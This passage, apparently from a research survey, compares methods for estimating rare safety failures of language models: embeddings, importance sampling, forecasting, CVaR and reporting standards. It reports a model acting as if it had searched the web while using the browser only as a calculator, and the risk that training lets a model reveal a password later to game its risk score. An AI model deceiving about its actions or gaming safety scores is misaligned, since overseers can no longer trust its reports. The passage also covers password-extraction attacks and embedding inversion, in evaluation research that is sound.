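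This agreement is consistent with the results of Rauba and colleagues. Qiao and colleagues averaged over 10,000 prompts to find which models are generally alike, so disagreements between encoders about individual responses could cancel out. Rauba and colleagues tested whether responses to one question had changed. Finding a tail failure is more like Rauba and colleagues' task, because the evidence may be a few responses to one prompt. The encoders could also agree because they share a weakness. If all of them are strongly sensitive to style and weakly sensitive to danger, they will produce similar maps and miss the same failures.

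Encoders generally place texts on the same topic close together, which is one reason to compare responses prompt by prompt. Style also strongly affects where they place a text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) relies on this effect, using an MMD with a Gaussian kernel to measure how far a model's writing is from human writing in the same register, or type of language use.

Some changes to a model, such as quantization, barely affect its response vectors. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the responses of full-precision and quantized models, using four encoders and 10,000 training responses per version. Accuracy was between about 49% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% when the responses came from different models.

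An encoder can process only a limited amount of text, so long responses are truncated. The main encoder used by Qiao and colleagues processed at most 1,024 tokens of each response, two alternatives were limited to 512, and the token-level check was limited to 256. In a sample of 2,400 responses, only 4.5% were longer than 512 tokens, so truncation had little effect on their map. But if a model begins with a long disclaimer and gives dangerous instructions after the cut-off, those instructions have no effect on the embedding.

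Safety influences response vectors to some extent. Kadadekar found that scores based on these vectors ranked safe responses above unsafe ones only moderately well, even with labelled failures. The separation may be clearer when all the responses come from one prompt. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the vectors of one model's 1,024 responses to each of three dangerous prompts. For two prompts, the safe and unsafe responses form distinct clusters. For the third, they overlap, although unsafe responses are more common on one side.

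These plots suggest that a per-prompt embedding could contain useful evidence about failures, since all the responses in each plot concern the same request and much of the remaining variation is between refusing and complying. But three prompts are too few to show how often embeddings separate responses this way. The colours in the plots show how likely each response is to be unsafe, based on a separate judgement of safety.

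## Methods that estimate rare failures directly

Evaluators who need a separate judgement of safety to interpret an embedding could instead use that judgement directly, by defining a failure, choosing a judge that can recognise it, and estimating how often it happens. Several recent methods do this for failures too rare to show up in an ordinary evaluation, and they are the main alternatives to embeddings.

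### Ten thousand responses per prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much an evaluation with one response per prompt can miss. They took 313 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, from the StrongREJECT benchmark and collected 10,000 responses to each from five small open-weight models at temperature 1. They also recorded one "greedy" response per prompt, for which the model always picks its most likely next token. A small language model trained as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

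| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after 1,000 responses per prompt.

These shares count a prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses the same as one that always fails, so they are not failure rates. They also depend heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of prompts would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is some reassurance, because even if all its flagged responses were false alarms spread evenly over the prompts, the judge's false-alarm rate would be only about 0.002%. The rate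 could be higher on other models' refusals.

### Importance sampling

The brute-force approach took 3.13 million responses per model. Angell and colleagues get similar estimates from fewer responses with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. The evaluator samples from a second model that fails much more often, then reweights each response to correct for the change of model.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the tested model gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the sampling model. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge considers y a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure rate is

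p(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y) = Σ Q(y | x) · [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] · h(y),

where the sums run over all possible responses. The last expression is an average over the sampling model's responses, so the evaluator can draw y₁, …, yₖ from that model and compute

p̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] · h(yᵢ).

Suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 responses, the sampling model fails half the time, and every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under the sampling model. Each sampled failure therefore gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 responses, the weights of about 250 failures add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need five million responses to be as precise, and 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

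Real savings are smaller because the weights vary from one harmful response to another. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also tried it on 20 leading questions designed to draw out flattery and 20 designed to draw out invented facts, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

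These comparisons cannot validate the smallest estimates. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out prompts for which brute force found no failure. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check by counting.

Importance sampling is right on average only if the sampling model can produce every failure that the tested model can. In practice, the sampling model must also produce each important kind of failure fairly often. Suppose half of the tested model's failures are of a kind that the sampling model produces once in a million responses. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate would be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

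The method also requires the tested model's weights, which outside evaluators of most commercial models don't have. Every error the judge makes carries over into the method's estimates.

Because each estimate took less computation, the researchers could test how much wording affects the failure rate. They had another language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none intended to get around the models' rules. Some rewordings changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. On a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. This sensitivity is a problem for any method that uses results from similar prompts, including the conditional mean embedding.

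Other researchers have used different samplers or studied narrower events. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample responses with a random walk that favours extreme scores. Their experiments measure the readability of simple stories, not safety. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the probability that a prompt from a given distribution makes one particular token the model's most likely output. In its experiments, importance sampling had a lower average error than extrapolation from fitted distributions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work to probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using the model's internal activations.

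### Estimating a rare event in stages

An evaluator without access to the model's weights can still do better than counting failures if severity can be scored on a scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, which needs only prompts and responses. The evaluator sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. The lowest severity score among these becomes the threshold. The evaluator then makes 900 small changes to the prompts it kept, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold. The most severe tenth of the new set gives a higher threshold, and the process repeats until enough responses count as failures. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability of failure by 0.1.

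In one test, the failure was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure on average. In four configurations where Eshra and colleagues could also count failures directly, the averaged estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the counts.

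Length increases gradually, but the severity of many safety failures doesn't. If a judge gives every refusal a severity of 0, the search has no worst tenth to keep and nothing to guide it. The prompts in this study were also 40-token strings from an artificial distribution. Changing that distribution altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

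### Forecasting the worst prompts

An evaluation may include 1,000 prompts while the deployed model receives billions, so the evaluation will probably miss the worst prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad those prompts will be. They estimate Q(n), the per-prompt failure rate that one prompt in n exceeds. For example, Q(100,000) is roughly the highest failure rate to expect among 100,000 prompts.

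The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each per-prompt failure rate p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends the line to rarer prompts. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, and another such step gives 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for one in 100,000. The method can be used even if the evaluation contains no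 actual failures, provided the evaluator can estimate such small rates.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. In most experiments, "failure" meant producing one fixed harmful sentence, because the chance of a fixed sentence can be calculated from a model's token probabilities without sampling.

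The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. However, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% accuracy figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

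Harmful instructions can take many forms, so a fixed sentence represents them poorly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the test covered substances for which the highest rate in 100 prompts was below 50%, and the rates were large enough to measure by sampling.

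The same line can predict the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Training a model so that the forecast holds

The straight-line forecast can be badly wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They defined the failure rate as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

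They trace the error to three sources. The first is noise from relying on the few highest scores, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line is fitted to ten points. The second is curvature, since the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The third is a missing kind of prompt, which always lowers the forecast. If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model.

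Their main language-model experiment is a game in which the system prompt contains a password that the model must never reveal. Most user prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract it, and 0.32% are much stronger attacks. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into a small set representing the evaluation and a large set representing deployment. They use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

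This could reward a model for becoming reliably dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a training signal only when following it would lower a risk score.

With this safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary training against revealing the password. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent simply to score well. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

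A model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its response. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer responses per model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. But the largest model they trained has 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of prompt it had seen in training. A developer who trains a model this way can no longer rely on the risk score to measure its safety, and needs other measures to check the result.

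### Averaging over the worst prompts

A report can describe how failure rates vary across the tested prompts without extrapolating to others. It can give a quantile, the failure rate that a chosen share of prompts do not exceed, which financial analysts call value at risk. It can also give conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean failure rate on a chosen share of the worst prompts, such as the worst 5%.

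Models C and D from the pooling example both fail on 1% of responses to 100 prompts, but C's failures are spread evenly across the prompts and D's all fall on one. A third model, E, has the same average failure rate but fails 20% of the time on each of five prompts and never on the other 95.

| Per-prompt failure rate | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 0% | 20% |
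| CVaR, worst 5% of prompts | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Highest | 1% | 100% | 20% |

The 99th percentile misses D's faulty prompt, since 99 of the 100 prompts have a rate of 0%. CVaR includes it but cannot distinguish D from E. An evaluator who reports both CVaR and the highest rate could tell all three models apart, in units readers can understand without knowing what a kernel is.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows each rate exactly. With ten responses per prompt, about 10 of C's 100 prompts would produce a failure by chance, so each of those would have an estimated rate of at least 10%. The estimate of C's CVaR would then be about 10% instead of 1%. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the worst prompts using one batch of responses and estimate their rates from a new batch.

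In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) used CVaR to compare eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They applied it to judges' severity scores on a single response per prompt, so it reflects chance variation as well as differences between prompts. In this dataset, the average would have been an adequate guide to which models had the worst tails, although *SHARP* argues that averages hide the worst behaviour. Only one pair of models changes places between the two rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). The means also differ more in relative terms, by a factor of 14 between the best and worst models, compared with 5 for CVaR.

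### What a finite test can certify

Forecasts and tail averages both extend a claim from tested prompts to untested ones. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when a limited number of tests can justify such a claim.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average failure rate in each of m settings, such as different countries or professions, to within an error of ε. If the settings have no prompts in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε². If their prompts overlap, the evaluator can test one shared set of prompts and reweight the results for each setting, which is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of responses. The number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of m, multiplied by a measure of how well one distribution of prompts can cover all the settings. Neither result requires assumptions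 about how the model works.

A claim that a model never fails, or fails on at most a certain number of prompts, is much harder to support. The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a single hidden block of inputs. Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 ones and zeros, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and the hidden block contains 275,000 of them. An evaluator who makes a million queries has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If every query misses it, both models give the same results. Choosing each query based on earlier results doesn't help, and neither does knowing that the model is small, because a very simple program can implement such a block.

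Wu and colleagues prove this for simple logic circuits and expect similar limits for language models. The limit applies to kernel mean embeddings as well as counts, since both use only the responses the evaluator has collected. An evaluator can certify more if the model's structure links tested inputs to untested ones. For example, any two functions in one class from the paper disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose a wrong one. Nobody has shown that the failures of language models have this kind of structure, and the effect of small rewordings on Phi-4 suggests that they don't.

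### How the embedding compares

The direct methods and the embedding differ in what the evaluator must supply and what each can find. The last row refers to the MMD with a fixed kernel.

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed | Samples needed | Can it notice an undefined failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A verdict on each sampled response | Model weights | About 500 responses per prompt for a rate near 1 in 10,000 | No |
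| RareTrap | A graded severity score | Responses | 3,700 for a rate near 3 in 10,000 | No |
| Extreme-value forecast | Per-prompt failure rates | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | No |
| CVaR | Per-prompt failure rates | Responses | Enough to estimate the worst prompts' rates | No |
| Embedding | None on single responses, but a trusted reference | Responses | Grows as 1/ε² for failure rate ε | Yes, if it is common enough and the kernel separates it |

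The embedding needs no labels, so it is most useful when people disagree about what counts as a failure. Direct estimates change with the definition, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three. The first counts only harmful responses, the second adds other non-refusals, and the third also adds gibberish. An embedding doesn't depend on the definition of failure, but someone still has to read responses to find out whether a difference is dangerous.

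The embedding needs only a model's responses, which is an advantage over importance sampling but not over other methods that work from responses alone. However, it needs far larger samples. The earlier MMD example needed 46.5 million responses per side at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The strongest claim for kernel mean embeddings is that they might reveal a failure nobody had thought to define. An AI auditor that is not limited to predefined failures is a serious alternative for this purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the opening of a real conversation with an older model and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then estimated the rates of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, while a separate audit looked for new ones. The study covered about 1.3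 million conversations across four releases.

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in that period, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They report that their audit of simulated conversations would have found this before release. This evidence is retrospective and covers one fairly common behaviour. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million simulated ones. They also underestimated how often a known failure would occur, predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 when the actual figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

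This failure would probably have been hard to detect with an embedding. At 35.2 per 100,000, 1.3 million responses would contain about 460 cases, well below √n, which is about 1,140. The final text of each response might also look normal, so the evaluator would have to include the model's tool use in the data the kernel compares. An auditor who reads complete records one at a time can recognise a single case.

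Some harms don't appear in any single response. Suppose a model recommends each of five equally good suppliers 20% of the time, and after an update it recommends one of them 60% of the time and the others 10% each. No recommendation breaks a rule, so a judge who reads responses one by one would pass them all. With an exact-match kernel on the supplier's name, the MMD² between the two versions is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, and about thirty responses from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. Counting recommendations by supplier would show the change just as clearly, but the evaluator would have to think of doing so. With a general text encoder, the evaluator would not have to name suppliers in advance, provided the encoder gave enough weight to which supplier the response recommends.

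## What an evaluation report could print

AILuminate can print its result as a grade such as "Good". A kernel mean embedding is a function with a value at every possible text, so a report has to represent it in another form. The report could print distances, a list of numbers that approximates the function, the response vectors or their similarities, or a selection of responses to read.

### From a distance to a list of responses

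The shortest summary a report could print is the distance between the model's responses and a named reference distribution, such as the previous version's responses. This distance is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the text encoder and its version, the kernel and its width, and the number of responses. Evaluators should also print how large a distance can arise by chance, which they can measure by comparing two batches of responses from the same version of the model.

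With ten responses per prompt, the uncertainty is large. If a model fails nine times out of ten, the 95% interval for its failure rate on that prompt runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the MMD² between safe responses and failures is 1, the MMD² for that prompt could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.

Random features let a report carry the embedding itself, approximately, as a list of numbers. A Gaussian kernel of width σ equals the average of cos(ω·(y − y')) when each entry of the frequency ω varies at random with a standard deviation of 1/σ. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, an evaluator can draw D/2 frequencies and replace each response vector y with D numbers,

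z(y) = √(2/D) · (cos ω₁·y, sin ω₁·y, cos ω₂·y, sin ω₂·y, …).

The inner product of z(y) and z(y') is then close to k(y, y'). The average of z over a model's responses approximates its embedding, and the squared distance between two such averages approximates the MMD². Computation time grows with the number of responses, not the number of pairs, as *DP-MERF* (2020) explains. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) concludes that, for the Gaussian kernel, pairing sines with cosines works better than the common alternative, cosines with random shifts.

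The typical error in one similarity k is (1 − k²)/√D. With D = 1,000 features, that is about 0.006 for two refusals with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.03 for a refusal and a set of instructions with a similarity of 0.1. To halve the error, an evaluator needs four times as many features. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), a survey, reports that the number of features needed to keep every similarity in a finite set accurate grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

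The relative error of this approximation is the same for rare failures as for common ones, because if a share ε of responses are failures, both the MMD² and its approximation contain the factor ε². With D = 1,000 and an MMD² of 1 between safe responses and failures, the relative error is typically 9% or less. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) gives a related bound for arbitrary pairs of distributions. Sampling error is separate, and the √n limit still applies.

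With 1,000 features for each of 300 prompts, the file would hold 300,000 numbers and take up about a megabyte. Readers could use it to calculate the average of any function in the kernel's space, but they could not examine individual responses or change the kernel. Publishing all 3,000 response vectors would let them choose their own kernel. A table of pairwise similarities would fix the kernel without publishing the vectors.

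Comparing all pairs among 3,000 responses requires computing about 4.5 million similarities. Comparing two versions prompt by prompt requires only 57,000 across all prompts, since each prompt has 45 pairs within each version and 100 pairs between them. Computing time is not an obstacle at this size.

The responses that the witness function ranks highest are the only form that a reader can understand without any mathematics.

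### An invented report

All figures in the following report are invented. An evaluator sends each of 300 prompts to a new version of a model ten times and compares the responses with ten per prompt from the previous version. The judge has the same error rates as before (it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses), and a person reviews every response it flags.

| Line of the report | Invented result | Tail failure it can reveal | Cost |
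|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score | 98.8% (95% interval 98.1% to 99.5%) | None in particular | 3,000 responses and verdicts |
| Failures per prompt | None on 276 prompts, one on 20, two on 2, three on 1, nine on 1 | A prompt that nearly always fails; scattered lapses | Nothing extra |
| Failure rate on the worst 5% of prompts | 18%, or 8% on fresh responses | Failures concentrated in a few prompts | 150 more responses and verdicts |
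| Largest per-prompt MMD² from the previous version | 0.80 (prompt 212), 0.60 (prompt 45), 0.27 (prompt 118) | A frequent new behaviour that the judge's rules omit | 3,000 responses from the previous version, 57,000 similarities |
| Responses sent for review | 66 flagged by the judge, 36 of them real failures; 25 ranked highest by the witness function | A single flagged failure; a cluster of new responses | A person reads 82 responses |

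The counts show that nine of the 36 confirmed failures come from prompt 212, which cannot be seen from the average. The interval around the average accounts for this clustering, so it is almost twice as wide as it would be if all 3,000 responses were treated as independent.

The worst 5% of prompts are the 15 with the most failures. Their failure rate of 18% is too high because the evaluator chose them for their failures. Ten new responses to each prompt give 12 failures in 150, or 8%, and nine of those 12 again come from prompt 212.

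The distances use the same similarities as the earlier examples, and the previous version refused on all three listed prompts. Prompt 212 has the largest distance, but the judge had already found its failures. On prompt 45, the new refusals are only longer and more apologetic. Prompt 118 is about a painkiller overdose, and in six of ten responses the new version sends the user to one named private clinic. The judge passed them all because its rules cover dangerous instructions but not commercial steering.

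A permutation test gives prompt 118 a p-value of about 0.011. Roughly three of 300 unchanged prompts could reach that level by chance, so this finding would not pass a strict test, and someone has to read the six responses.

The 20 prompts with a single failure have an estimated MMD² of zero, because a lone failure resembles nothing else the model wrote. The witness function misses these failures for the same reason. The 25 responses it ranks highest are, in order, the ten harmless refusals from prompt 45, the six referrals from prompt 118 and the nine failures from prompt 212.

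The example favors the embedding because the tone changes on only one prompt. A change in tone on every prompt would have hidden the six referrals, so this line of the report is most useful for small updates. It also cannot show a fault that both versions share, because a shared fault adds nothing to the distance between them.

### What reporting standards ask for

Current standards already call for parts of this report, chiefly the intervals and the check on the judge. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to report the number of test items, an example item with a response, statistics such as the mean and maximum, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs. Developers who use an automatic grader should say whether anyone compared it with human graders. Developers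 can leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent body and print its statement.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has an interval from 74% to 89%. It also recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. In the invented report, the public could see the counts and distances, but only the trusted bodies and the developer could see the failures on prompt 212.

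*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This check establishes a judge's general accuracy but gives little evidence about tail failures. In the invented report, the judge probably missed about four failures among the 2,934 responses it passed, and a random sample of 100 of those responses would have about a one in eight chance of containing any of them. The guidance also excludes adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up much of safety evaluation. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

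*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft of voluntary guidance written for the US standards agency NIST, is less demanding. It recommends that developers publish evaluation results but leaves breakdowns of performance and measures of uncertainty optional. A developer could follow the default template and still print only an average.

Releasing the results for each prompt would go much further. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, the model's responses and their scores by default, wherever law and ethics allow. Its repository, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses to 160,000 items. One analysis covers 1,000 simple deduction questions, such as which animal a character fears. The questions fell into three clusters that largely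 matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". The models' scores therefore partly reflected a tendency to answer with certain animals, which an average could not show.

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) provide a shared file format with an optional companion file for prompts, responses and scores. When they reran some published evaluations, they found that one set of official zero scores came from empty responses, which the scores alone would not have shown.

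Publishing a test's prompts can spoil the test, because they may enter the training data of later models. The item-level proposal would let evaluators withhold some items, verify who gets access, or delay release. According to ISED, only withholding a large proportion of the items substantially reduces the risk.

### Units, encoders and kernels

An MMD² of 0.27 has no obvious meaning, unlike a failure rate of 1%. Evaluators can supply a scale by printing the MMD² values for known changes, such as a different sampling temperature or a model deliberately made to fail 5% of the time. Readers can then judge how large a change is but not how harmful it is, so no release rule should depend on MMD² alone.

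The choice of text encoder can reverse a result, as it did in the role-instruction experiment. A company may also update or withdraw its encoder. A developer who kept only last year's vectors could not then compare them with this year's, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. Using an encoder with published weights and keeping the original responses avoids this problem, since anyone who has the responses can encode them again. Repeating the analysis with a second encoder shows how much the result depends on the choice of encoder.

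A developer could also choose a kernel that makes differences look small. If the evaluator in the invented report made the Gaussian kernel ten times wider, the MMD² for prompt 212 would fall from 0.80 to 0.026 for the same responses. The p-value would stay at about 0.0001, because widening the kernel also shrinks the distances for the shuffled responses. Printing p-values would therefore expose this trick, but not an encoder that ignores the relevant difference, so an outside body should fix the encoder and kernel before anyone sees the results. A developer can also manipulate averages with easy prompts or a lenient judge, but readers can detect a lenient judge by reading a few responses.

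Few readers could check an embedding, but few can check current reports either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Developers already leave out basic details, and an embedding would require them to report an encoder, a kernel and a reference as well. The *Evaluation Cards* system offers separate views for researchers and policy readers, which would suit a report with both counts and kernel embeddings.

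### Recovering text from vectors

Attackers can often turn response vectors back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested an attack on three encoders with texts of 60 to 80 characters. For the most vulnerable encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Dangerous responses are usually much longer, so exact recovery is less likely, but an attacker may need to recover only one ingredient or name.

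The original version of this attack needed a separate model for each encoder, trained on about five million pairs of texts and vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need this training. It recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the emails tested from the energy company Enron, whichever encoder was used.

According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the reconstruction attacks it surveys all need either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A report has to name its encoder so that others can check it, but this also gives attackers the access they need.

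Adding random noise to the vectors is a common defence, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise without using any clean vectors. A table of similarities is safer, but Gaussian similarities reveal the distances between vectors. A reader who knew the texts of about a thousand ordinary refusals could therefore work out the position of an unknown response in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

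Averaging random features mixes several responses, which should make it harder to recover any one of them, but if all ten responses to a prompt are nearly the same, their average is close to the features of a single response. *DP-MERF* combines random features with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the published numbers. This protection conflicts with the purpose of the report, because noise that hides any single response also hides a single failure. For hazardous prompts, evaluators would do better to publish the counts and distances and give the vectors only to a trusted body.

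### Replacing the average or adding to it

The best argument for replacing the average is that buyers compare models by whatever number is at the top of the report, and developers train their models to raise it. An embedding would force readers to ask a specific question, and they could use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the evaluator ran the test. The embedding can also keep the average score as a separate component if the evaluator adds the product of two responses' safety scores to the kernel.

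That last point also weakens the argument, since anyone could extract the average and put it back on a leaderboard. Replacing the averaged scores would cause a more serious problem if the evaluator also dropped the judge's counts. In the invented report, 27 of the 36 confirmed failures fall on prompts whose MMD² is 0.07 or less. A reader who saw only the distances would probably overlook all 27.

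As a supplement, the embedding only has to justify the extra work it requires. Here, that means obtaining the previous version's responses, which the developer may already have, and reading 16 responses that the reviewer would not otherwise have read. The evaluator then learns about prompt 118, which an AI auditor reading the responses one by one might miss, as with the earlier supplier recommendations.

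Most of the improvement over the average still comes from the failure counts, which need no kernel. Adding kernel distances can also mislead readers who take a small distance to mean that nothing is wrong. So beside each distance, the report should print the smallest failure rate the test could have detected, which by the earlier calculation is nine failures in ten responses to a prompt.
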